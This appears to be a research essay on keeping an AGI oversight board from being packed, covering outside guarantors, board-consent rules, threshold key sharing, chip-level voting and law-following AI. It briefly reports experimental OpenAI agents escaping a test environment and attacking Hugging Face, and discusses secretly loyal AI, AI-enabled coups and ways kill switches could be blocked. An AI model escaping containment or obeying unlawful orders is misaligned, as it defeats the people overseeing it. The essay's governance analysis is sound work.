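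A government can protect investors' money while taking over a company's board, as the US did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with private shareholders. A federal regulator took control of both in September 2008, during the financial crisis. Washington made sure that foreign central banks, which held large amounts of the companies' debt, got their money, but shareholders lost their say over the boards. In March 2025 the regulator's director, William Pulte, removed 14 directors across the two companies and became chairman of both boards. A 2008 statute gave the regulator unusually wide powers, so the case doesn't show that Washington could do this to any company.

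Whoever designs the shares could also control the company's board without the state's help. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each and class C shares carry 1,000, so 1,001 class C shares would outvote a million class A shares. Bostrom also wants voting rights spread widely, but suggests giving class C shares to "key parties" as founder shares. The founding faction would then choose the directors, and foreign investors would mostly hold a claim on the profits.

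### How a guarantor can fail

A guarantor may depend on the body it is supposed to restrain. California's agreement with OpenAI records that the company brings the state thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year, and the first commitment in the agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. Nothing suggests that this changed Bonta's decision, but an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. A government could put similar pressure on a national court by controlling the court's budget and appointments.

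Several guarantors are harder to capture than one. Suppose any one guarantor can stop an unlawful change, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing to do so. If their failures are independent, two guarantors will both fail 9 per cent of the time, and three will all fail 2.7 per cent of the time. The failures may not be independent, though, since guarantors can have ties to each other. Bonta and Jennings, for example, belong to the same party and coordinated their reviews. Extra guarantors also block more useful changes if each can veto lawful amendments. If each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of useful amendments, three acting independently will block about 27 per cent. It therefore makes sense to let several bodies challenge breaches of the rules but give only one a veto over changing them.

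Even a guarantor willing to enforce the rules may lack the information to do so. The 2025 agreement promised California's attorney general regular meetings and timely information. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena served on 29 September, and ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November. California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

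Bonta did sue within about four months of the attack, but under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so the suit doesn't test whether the attorney general would defend the nonprofit's control of the board. Even packing the board could go unnoticed if a secret AGI project classified the names of its board members. The law could require the project to tell the guarantor about every appointment and rule change, and let any board member bring a complaint without the project's permission. It could also set a deadline for the guarantor to act or publish its reasons for not acting.

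Foreign guarantors also face the complaint that they have no right to decide another country's affairs. During the Bosnian debate, a speaker named Selak called the foreign judges a humiliation for all the country's peoples, according to *СЕЛАК* (2026) from Srna, Republika Srpska's official news agency. Andorra's constitutional court has had French and Spanish members, contrary to Selak's claim that no other constitutional court has foreigners deciding such matters. The objection still has political force, and Cyprus, which put a neutral foreigner at the head of its constitutional court in 1960, lost that court within a few years. Limiting a foreign guarantor to disputes about the board's composition would help, because it would then have no say over whether to train or release a model. A court that can strike down changes would fit that limit better than an outsider who appoints voting members.

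The rules would be hardest to enforce against a government that already controls AGI. Dodik lost office because police, judges and election officials in Bosnia were still prepared to carry out a court's decision. Forethought fears that AI could replace such people, which would remove that safeguard. Foreign data centres would give a guarantor some physical leverage, but a government with a large lead could move its most important work home before attacking the board. Bostrom presents open global investment mainly as a model for the period before full superintelligence.

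A guarantor is therefore most likely to succeed early on, while the project still needs money, chips and staff from people who will obey a court. The law could require the guarantor to certify the board's composition before each major training run, and require suppliers to withhold computing power until it does. The government would then need the guarantor's cooperation to continue training, so it couldn't pack the board and carry on for years while waiting for a judgment.

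## Requiring the board's own consent to any change

An own-consent rule lets the board veto changes to its size and selection rules. The members will notice an attempt to add seats before any outsider does, and they can refuse without going to court. But the rule protects any majority, including one that someone has packed through ordinary appointments. A later government could not then undo the packing by adding seats or changing the selection rules unless that majority agreed.

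### What the members can refuse

Laws and charters give boards four different rights under this heading.

| The board's right | What it blocks | Power it gives sitting members |
|---|---|---|
| To be consulted | Sudden or secret changes | Delay, and a public objection |
| To be the only body that can propose a change | Changes that outsiders start | They can keep a bad rule by doing nothing |
| To veto a change | Any change the board opposes | They can also demand something in return for consent |
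| To choose its own successors | Packing through ordinary appointments | They can hand control to like-minded people indefinitely |

A board that chooses its own successors but cannot veto changes to its size or selection rules can be packed with new members. Dartmouth's trustees chose their own successors, but New Hampshire created nine new seats without their consent and filled them itself. If a board has a veto but outsiders appoint its members, the appointers can still take control more slowly by replacing opponents as they leave.

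The effect of a veto also depends on how many members must consent. Suppose five of seven members oppose the packer, and each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to threats or favours, independently of the others. If a majority must consent, the packer needs two of the five and has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding. If all seven must consent, the chance is one in 100,000. But if each member has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a useful reform, it passes 99.7 per cent of the time under majority consent and only 48 per cent under unanimity.

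Unanimity has another advantage against packing. Adding loyal members makes a majority easier to reach, but it doesn't make a member who refuses any easier to persuade.

### Two international courts

EU law gives judges the weakest right over the size of one court, the General Court. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can request a change in the number of General Court judges but can't block one. A treaty fixes the Court of Justice's own size at one judge from each member state, but the General Court's size is set in a document called the Statute. Under Article 281 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, can amend most of the Statute by ordinary legislation. They can act at the request of the Court of Justice, or on a proposal from the European Commission after consulting the Court.

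A duty to consult still has some legal force. In 1980 the Court of Justice annulled a regulation on the sweetener isoglucose because the Council had adopted it without waiting for the European Parliament's opinion. A government required to consult an AGI board would at least have to reveal its plan and wait for an answer.

The General Court was later enlarged at the request of another court. In 2011 the Court of Justice asked for 12 more judges on the General Court, to clear a backlog. Governments couldn't agree on which countries would get them, so in 2014 the Court of Justice proposed a second judge for every country instead. A 2015 regulation then doubled the General Court from 28 judges to 56 in stages. The General Court's own president argued publicly against the doubling. If an AGI board works in panels or under a parent agency, the right to consent should therefore belong to the members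 whose votes the change would dilute.

The Court of Justice has a stronger right over the number of its advocates general, who advise the judges in public before they rule. The treaty provides for eight, and governments can add more only if the Court asks and they all agree. The Court asked, and there have been 11 since 2015.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule for judges. It sets their number at 18, which is still the number today. The court's presidency, made up of three of the judges, may propose an increase and must give reasons, and two thirds of the member states must then approve. After an increase, the presidency may propose a reduction if the workload allows, but never below 18. The number then falls only as judges' terms expire, so a hostile majority of states can't use this procedure to abolish the seats of judges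 it dislikes.

States can bypass the presidency by amending the treaty itself, though seven eighths of them would have to ratify the amendment. The rule on judges' terms is a larger gap, because the Rome Statute lists it among the "institutional" provisions, which any state may propose to change and two thirds of the states can amend without the presidency's agreement. Someone who couldn't add seats could try to shorten terms instead. Changing any of an AGI board's composition rules should therefore require the board's consent.

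### The press charter: the board and Parliament together

Britain went further after a public inquiry into misconduct by newspapers. The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) created a Recognition Panel, which decides whether a regulator set up by the press meets certain standards. Changing the charter requires the panel's unanimous approval, a two-thirds vote in each house of Parliament, and in some cases the Scottish Parliament's approval, as the media law blog Inforrm (2013) explains. The two-thirds figure counts only members who vote. The charter also bars politicians from the panel and the body that appoints it.

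According to Boyle (2013), in *Government offers publishers final deal on Royal Charter*, earlier drafts required only the parliamentary vote, and ministers added the panel's veto, which required its unanimous agreement, in October 2013 as a late concession to keep the newspaper industry's support. The newspapers wanted protection from politicians, and a unanimity rule for the panel offered more of it than a vote among politicians.

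The two requirements don't have equal legal backing. Ministers can normally amend a royal charter through the Privy Council, so Parliament restricted that power in section 96 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. Public Law for Everyone's *Leveson, the royal charter and entrenchment* (2013) sets out the proposed clause, which bars ministers from recommending an amendment, or the panel's dissolution, unless they have met any requirement in the charter "for Parliament to approve" it. On that wording, the statute enforces the two-thirds votes but not the panel's consent, which rests on the charter alone. The draft charter also dealt with amendment and dissolution in separate clauses, so an AGI board would need a veto over both.

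Parliament can also bypass the arrangement by passing a law. In a debate on 4 December 2013 (Parallel Parliament, 2013), a speaker called the protection "illusory" for that reason. The speaker also doubted that two-thirds majorities were as rare as the charter's supporters assumed, since emotive causes can produce them. A supporter of the charter, writing on Inforrm (2013), conceded that Parliament could pass any law on the press by a simple majority, but stressed how hard it was to change the charter itself.

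The concession mattered. A section of another 2013 act would have made many publishers outside a recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs when someone sued them. This was the main reason for a newspaper to join one. No government brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it by ordinary vote in 2024. The panel kept its seats, rules and veto, but most large newspapers had no reason to care about its decisions.

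### Three boards at AI developers

Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), an amendment needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the board, and a majority of the trustees who manage the board's money, so the board can veto any amendment. A committee of the board chooses candidates for new seats, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees may remove a member for misconduct but not for the member's decisions about content.

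Two features weaken that protection. The charter allows 11 to 40 members and provides that the board will grow or shrink "as appropriate", without naming who decides. If all 11 members of a minimum-sized board opposed an amendment, 12 new supporters would outvote them with no change to the charter. The selection committee could block such appointments, but Meta could influence the committee indirectly. Meta appoints the trustees, the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) make the trust responsible for appointing and removing co-chairs, and the co-chairs manage membership selection. Nothing suggests that Meta has used its influence this way.

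Meta's own veto has mattered more in practice. Quartz (2026) reports that board members want to offer their services to AI companies, which would require changes to the board's legal documents, but Meta has not moved forward with the idea. When several parties must consent, the company being overseen can block changes to the board's powers as easily as the board can block changes to its own seats.

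Anthropic, the developer of Claude, puts a self-selecting body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, above its directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Four of the five founding trustees had left by early 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined that October. So self-selection has not kept the same people in place, although earlier trustees chose each new one.

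According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, the trust has the general power to elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board's authorised members. Fixing a share of the seats is a better defence than fixing a number, because the company can't dilute the trust's directors by adding ordinary ones. Vacancies can still weaken the trust's majority. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, as of early October the trust had left one of its four seats on the seven-member board empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who could break a tie.

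The terms for changing the trust without its consent have changed. In 2023 a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it alone, and Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this a "failsafe" against the trustees. The required supermajority was to rise as the technology grew more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not disclosed the threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few large investors could meet it. The charter in force just before the filing had no such override, so loops inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

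The 2026 structure shifts power towards people inside the company. A single share held by the seven co-founders' company will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and employees will receive a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. The founders, however, lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors can no longer override the trustees, but the managers whom the trustees supervise can, with their staff's support.

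OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests how staff might use such a vote. At the time, the directors of its nonprofit elected and removed one another, and no shareholder could overrule them. Three directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six had not agreed on successors. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four votes would not have been a majority on the earlier board of nine. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. On 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman and form a new board of three. Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

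At OpenAI, nobody broke or changed the rules, and the outgoing directors had to consent to their replacement. They used that power to obtain an outside investigation and keep Altman off the new board at first, but they couldn't hold their seats without destroying the organisation they were supposed to govern. A government board would be backed by statute and wouldn't depend on investors, but its members could face the same choice if the project's scientists threatened to resign. A compulsory delay before any consent took effect would help against bullying by a minister, but it would have helped less at OpenAI, where the staff might have left before the delay ended.

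### When members fear the next vote

Self-selection also affects which changes honest members will accept. The self-stable voting rules discussed earlier assume that the voters stay the same, but a board that admits new members changes who votes next. *Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts, 2015) examines groups of this kind. A majority may want to enlarge the club once and then fix its size, but the enlarged club may vote to grow again. Members who foresee this will take it into account in the first vote.

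That can block a change everyone likes. Suppose a board with two members, A and B, is considering adding C. Any change needs the consent of more than half of the current members, so A and B must both agree to admit C, but once C joins, any two of the three can make the next change. The numbers below show how much each person values each possible board per year.

| Members of the board | A | B | C |
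|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Both A and B prefer the three-person board to the present one. But once C has joined, B and C can expel A and do better still. A therefore compares 5 a year for ever with 7 for one year and nothing afterwards. If a benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit now, A refuses when

5/(1 − δ) > 7, which reduces to δ > 2/7.

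So A votes against admitting C unless A cares very little about the future. If expelling a member required everyone's consent, including that member's, A could safely admit C. A strong own-consent rule can therefore make sitting members more willing to enlarge a board, because newcomers don't threaten their seats.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin prove a general version in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). When people are patient enough, an arrangement lasts if no group with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would also last. In the example, the two-person board survives only because the better three-person board would not last. A board may therefore go unchanged for a long time because its members fear what would follow a change, rather than because they are satisfied with the rules.

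In Roberts's model of where such a process ends, people join a club in a fixed order, and later joiners always favour a larger club more than earlier ones do. The club's size then moves in one direction until it settles, and each choice matches the wishes of the member in the middle of the order. In a club of five, that is the third member. If the club grows to nine, it is the fifth, who wants a larger club than the third did. A founding majority that approves a modest expansion can therefore give control of the next decision to someone with different aims.

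Fixing the number of seats removes that drift but not the struggle over replacements. In *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, Cai and Feng model a club with a fixed number of seats and two rival types of member. The majority type shares a fixed prize each period. Members vote on a newcomer, and then one of the old members, chosen at random, leaves. In a three-member club split two to one, admitting a minority candidate gives the majority a two-thirds chance of losing a member and, with it, control. When the prize is large compared with the value of good candidates, the majority never takes that risk, however able the candidate, so whichever type starts in power keeps it forever.

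Requiring unanimity for new members helps only if the rivalry between the two sides is mild. In that case, standards rise because both sides must accept each candidate. If the rivalry is fierce, each side vetoes the other's candidates, and the club can go a long time without appointing anyone. Members of Cai and Feng's club compete for a prize such as research money, which an AGI board would not hand out. But board members who think a rival majority would approve a catastrophic AI model would have even stronger reasons to keep control.

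### Who can overrule the board

The central objection to own-consent rules is that nobody would oversee the board. A board that can veto changes and choose its successors could become lazy, or too close to the companies whose staff it recruits, and still refuse every reform. It could also use its veto to bargain for wider powers. Voters who disagreed with its judgment about the risks of AI would have no lawful way to replace it. Courts are similarly independent, but they apply laws that others write, while an AGI board would judge for itself how much risk a country should take.

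One reply is to let an outside body overrule the board at a high threshold. How much this weakens the lock depends on how the two forms of consent are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year someone trying to pack the board has a 2 per cent chance of obtaining its consent, and a hostile coalition has an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting the outside threshold.

| What a change needs | Chance in one year | Chance within 20 years |
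|---|---|---|
| Board's consent and the outside vote | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Board's consent alone | 2% | 33% |
| Either the board's consent or the outside vote | 2.98% | 45% |

The press charter follows the first row, so if the panel refuses a change, no vote under the charter can override it. Anthropic's 2023 terms were closer to the third, because stockholders could make changes without the trustees' consent. An override makes the board answerable, but it also gives anyone trying to pack the board a second way to do it. Raising the threshold for an override makes this harder, but it also makes reform harder. Index on Censorship's *Index responds to Leveson Royal Charter* (2013) warned that politicians could abuse even a two-thirds vote.

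Who holds the override matters at least as much as the threshold. Investors who can overrule a trust have a financial motive but don't run the company. Founders and employees do run it, so giving them the override gives them a say over the body that oversees them. In a state-run AGI project, the board oversees the government, so a legislature the government controls is a poor choice to hold the override, however large a majority it needs. A referendum, or a vote in two successive parliaments with an election between them, would involve people who don't command the project.

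The override could also be designed to work too slowly for someone trying to pack the board. For example, it might allow new seats to be added but only one to be filled each year. A packer who needed four new seats for a majority would have to wait for the fourth appointment, even after winning the outside vote, unless opponents left in the meantime. Reformers facing a stubborn board would wait just as long. That delay is acceptable if the board is merely too cautious, since a delayed model can still be trained later, but much harder to accept if the board has been approving dangerous models. The faster remedy in that case is a separate power to suspend approvals during the dispute, which would stop the project without giving anyone new seats.

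## Enforcing the membership rules through the AI system's keys and instructions

The legal locks described so far depend on people who will carry out a court's ruling, but a project that runs on AI may no longer need those people. Two technical measures could address this. Designers can give the board's members the cryptographic keys to the model, or train the model to refuse unlawful orders.

### How AI could weaken a court order

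Officials can decide the outcome of a constitutional crisis by refusing orders. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several South Korean commanders disobeyed orders in 2024, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. AI systems in the same posts might have obeyed those orders.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups predicts that public pressure will make government AI follow the law, and does not assume the AI would be loyal to a leader by default. It warns, however, about conflicting instructions. In one of its scenarios, a country under threat buys military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

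Court orders would also lose much of their force. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI agent, unlike an official, doesn't risk prison or a lawsuit for breaking the law. An agent built only to serve its boss would obey the law only to keep the boss out of trouble. Even if a judge ordered the boss to restrain the agent, it would still break the law whenever it could do so without exposing the boss.

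Packing a board would take far less than a coup, because whoever did it would need to control only the systems that start training runs, release models and record the board's votes.

The strongest doubts concern secret loyalties. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, raised several in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson said that armed forces vet what they buy, and that it may be too hard to build complex military systems that one AI can secretly control. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". As a rough basis for it, Davidson multiplied the probabilities of two steps, about 40 per cent each, which gives 16 per cent, and added that the total might be higher because there is more than one route to a coup.

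Those doubts apply less to a president who openly demands obedient systems, since he doesn't have to hide anything. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current US law to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief. Such an open demand is the bigger threat to the board of a state-run project.

### Splitting a key among the members

Threshold key sharing splits a secret into n shares, and any t of them together can recover it. In threshold encryption, as Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) define it, t holders can decrypt a message together, while t − 1 learn nothing about it. For an AGI board, the message would be the model's weights.

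The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method for sharing a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the members its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two members can draw the line and read off the 7. One member alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require a larger number of members, t, the dealer uses a curve that takes t points to determine. Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime. The members can also create the secret jointly, which matters because a project director who acted as dealer could keep a copy.

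When the membership changes, the existing holders can issue new shares without revealing the secret. In the example, the first two members could recover it as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Instead, each hides his or her share in a new random line, say 10 + x and 13 + 4x, and sends new member number j the height of that line at x = j. The new member combines the two numbers in the same way:

2(10 + j) − (13 + 4j) = 7 − 2j.

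Four new members would get the shares 5, 3, 1 and −1. These lie on a new line that still crosses the vertical axis at 7, so any two of them can recover the secret. Combining an old share with a new one gives the wrong answer, but two old shares still recover the secret. So the old holders must delete their shares, or the new group must encrypt the model again under a different key.

Reissuing shares requires the cooperation of t existing holders, which makes it a technical own-consent rule. Suppose the threshold is five shares and five members of a seven-member board oppose someone trying to pack it. A legislature could create eight new seats, enough to give the packer a formal two-thirds majority, but the new members would have no shares. Even with the other two original members' shares, the packer would still need three of the five opponents to reach the threshold.

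The same protection can shut out lawful successors. A retiring member can hand over their share. But if a member dies, the successor depends on the other six to reissue the share, and any two of them could block this by refusing. A court could jail those who refuse for contempt, but it could not calculate the missing share itself.

Lost shares are a more ordinary danger. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its election because decrypting the votes required all three trustees' shares of the key and one trustee had lost his, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts. The association then switched to a rule requiring only two of the three shares, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing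 a share, the old rule fails about 14 per cent of the time and the new one 0.7 per cent. However, the new rule also lets two trustees read the votes without the third.

### Nine governments and one model

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan would divide control of the model among its nine founding states. If this proves technically feasible, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to agree to decrypt them. Any four founders could therefore block decryption, including the four that matter to chipmaking.

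The US would have a majority of the treaty's weighted votes but only one of the nine parts of the model's weights. Even if it gained enough voting equity to rewrite the treaty alone, it would still need five other founders to unlock the model. However, the US might not accept that six other founders could unlock the model over its objections.

The scheme protects a model only while its weights are encrypted. Chips need unencrypted weights to run the model, and half of the project's computing power would be on US territory. If six founders agreed to one deployment, the US government could copy the weights while the model was running, and the other founders could then withhold only future models. A newly trained model could also be copied before it is encrypted, unless the training hardware prevents copying.

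The plan's second safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all nine founders could use. They are meant to stop the US from seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI. The plan doesn't specify how many founders must act together. If one is enough, a single captured government can halt the project, but if it takes six, the US and three allies can keep the machines running. The host country controls the building and the cables that carry the shutdown signal, so it could block the signal. A switch that stops the machines when a signal fails to arrive would be harder to defeat.

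### Votes built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would build the voting rule into the hardware. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would enforce rules on what the chip may compute. Changing those rules would require a software update with the right digital signatures.

They compare two ways to authorise an update. The first requires signatures from all of a small group of named approvers, probably major states, whose keys the manufacturer would load into each processor. The second requires k of n votes. Blocking an update then takes n − k + 1 votes. With nine voters and a threshold of six, three refusals still leave six in favour, so it takes four to block. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.)

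A large state with fewer votes than that would have reason to worry that the others could slow down a type of chip it relies on, or pressure it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto, and focus on named approvers. A state that couldn't predict whether it would be the target might still prefer voting, because then no single country could obstruct everyone else.

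Vetoes can also weaken the rules. If every approver must sign, the one most willing to take risks can block any new restriction. An AGI board would do better to require broad agreement to permit a dangerous step and less to forbid one.

Updates would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without a new one would lock. Expiry keeps everyone on the current rules, but it lets one approver demand concessions by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. But if a single signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Numbering every update and extension inside the signing device might prevent this, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

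With expiry, someone trying to pack the board couldn't simply wait out a dispute over membership, because the last agreed rules would lapse and the project would stop unless enough of the original signatories renewed them. None of this restrains a government with a large stock of ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie also warn that compromising one device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

### Could a model recognise a packed board?

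Keys limit who can use a model, and training can also limit what the model will do for those users. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors want AI agents in government to refuse orders that break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Forethought supports work on this. It also mentions a narrower minimum, that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but concedes that this would be hard to assess.

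Some violations would be easy for a model with access to the constitution to detect, such as twelve people voting when the text fixes seven seats. Lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to be the obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, and models have improved since.

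The larger gap is that a board can be packed lawfully. If a majority adds seats by amending an ordinary statute, the new members are validly appointed and a law-following model should obey them. The same is true where one coalition can amend the constitution, as in Mexico. Training a model to follow the law therefore strengthens legal limits on packing only where those limits already exist.

Disputed appointments are harder to handle. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a model might predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance of bribing the judges or hiding evidence. In Canada's Nadon case, a model would have had to predict the answer to a question that no court had settled. Many rules that bind the executive never reach a court, and those governing appointments to a secret AGI project could easily be among them.

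Correctly predicting a court's ruling might not help either. In 1956, it would have led a model to accept South Africa's enlarged Senate. Davidson suggested to AXRP that the AI predict how the judges would rule in good faith, so that capturing the court doesn't also capture the AI. But bad faith doesn't easily explain the South African ruling, since the Chief Justice had earlier ruled against the government.

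The model also needs information about who was appointed and how, and the project's leaders may control its inputs. The appointing bodies could sign each appointment with their own digital keys. A simple program could then check the signatures and count the seats, which would reduce reliance on the model's judgment. Anyone seeking to pack the board would then try to change the list of trusted keys, so that list would need the same protection as the board's size.

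Designers might tell the model to do nothing while a dispute over the board's membership lasts. That would let anyone with a plausible complaint stop the project, and it could also help someone trying to pack the board who controls only some of the systems. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of military AI were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90 per cent did nothing. Telling every system to obey the last undisputed board would avoid both problems, but it would keep that board in power for as long as its supporters could prolong the dispute.

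### Who writes the instruction

Developers set out a model's intended behaviour in a document called a model specification. In a state-run project, the people writing it would probably work for the executive branch, which is also the branch most likely to pack the board. The President can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to disregard them. If Congress couldn't, a President who had packed the board might tell the agents that it is valid.

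Tying the agents to court rulings concentrates power in a different way, since one district judge might change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

How the AI interprets law matters as much as the choice of court. Participants at the 2025 workshop asked whether a law-following AI should read laws by their wording or their purpose. In the South African case, a model trained to read laws by their wording would probably have reached the same result as the majority, and one trained to read them by their purpose the same result as Schreiner's dissent. Whoever chooses the method could therefore decide a packing dispute years in advance.

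The board could require a vote on the specification, much as the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI requires a two-thirds vote on limits to the specification. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove an instruction, so protecting the instruction requires protecting the weights. Forethought recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places and regularly checking the model against it. This would reveal tampering but wouldn't stop it. Using models from two developers to check each other would help more, though a single centralised project might have no second developer.

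### What could be built now

| Part of the system | Exists today | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Threshold encryption, already used in elections | Splitting a frontier model's key among governments or board members |
| Chips | Commercial security processors and tamper protection | Chips whose rules several states control by signature or vote |
| Shutdown | Operators' control of their own data centres | Kill switches that all nine founders can use |
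| Instructions | Companies' instructions to their agents to follow the law | A legal duty on government AI to refuse unlawful orders, including those of an unlawfully packed board |

The keys are closest to ready, and the US standards agency NIST is already standardising threshold methods. But Aarne and Petrie consider existing chip security too weak for rival states to rely on, because manufacturers designed it for commercial threats. The instructions have a more basic problem. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't yet know how to make an AI agent reliably do what its principal intends.

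A government could start by encrypting each finished model and giving the board's members shares of the key. The number of shares needed to decrypt the model would be low enough that the board could lose a few. Someone who wanted to pack the board and controlled the data centres could still train a replacement model, but that would take time and a lot of computing power, which outsiders might notice.

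## How a board with locked rules can still be disabled

A government that can't add members to an AGI oversight board or take away members' keys may still be able to dismiss members, leave seats empty, raise the quorum, cut the budget, narrow the board's remit or give its work to another body. These actions don't change the number of seats or the rules for filling them. Some need only an order from the executive, and a seat can be left empty without any order.

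### Dismissal after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. By statute, its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the President may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

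Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who must be able to remove anyone else who exercises it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, on the theory that their work was mostly legislative and judicial. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in federal court, and the Court treated all three as executive power.

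The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights a broader statement in the opinion, that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A board that could forbid a company to train a model would almost certainly fit that description. The President could then dismiss its members at will, whatever the founding statute provided, and could remove five opponents from a seven-member board in a day.

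A President who controlled the board's members could also use it to hold back AI companies he disliked and approve those he favoured. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take back powers of this kind. To prevent this, Congress could provide in advance that the board loses its powers if a court strikes down its members' protection from dismissal. But if the ban on unapproved training stayed in force, all frontier training would have to stop because the board could no longer approve it. If the ban lapsed too, frontier training would be unrestricted.

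The law is less settled for a board that oversees only a government project. Such a board would not act against private parties, and the Court left open whether Congress may protect officials who exercise no executive power from dismissal. However, a veto over a federal project would limit the President's control of the executive branch more directly than the FTC did. A board that could only give advice would have a better claim to protection. Designers of an American board may therefore have to choose between members who can refuse approval and members whom the President can't dismiss. Giving Congress the power of dismissal would not solve this, because under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

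The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the main exception so far. Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage fraud. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service says *Trump v. Cook* upheld the constitutionality of the governors' protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reads the ruling more narrowly, saying the majority left a lower court's order in force because Cook had had no chance to respond to the charge. The narrower reading seems safer, since the Court was deciding only whether to suspend that order.

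An AGI board could copy the Federal Reserve's statute but not its history, which the Court traces to the national banks of 1791 and 1816. *Cook* is more useful to drafters in countries where the law still allows protection from dismissal. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the statute doesn't mention notice or a hearing, so a founding law should expressly require both.

### Boards with only one party

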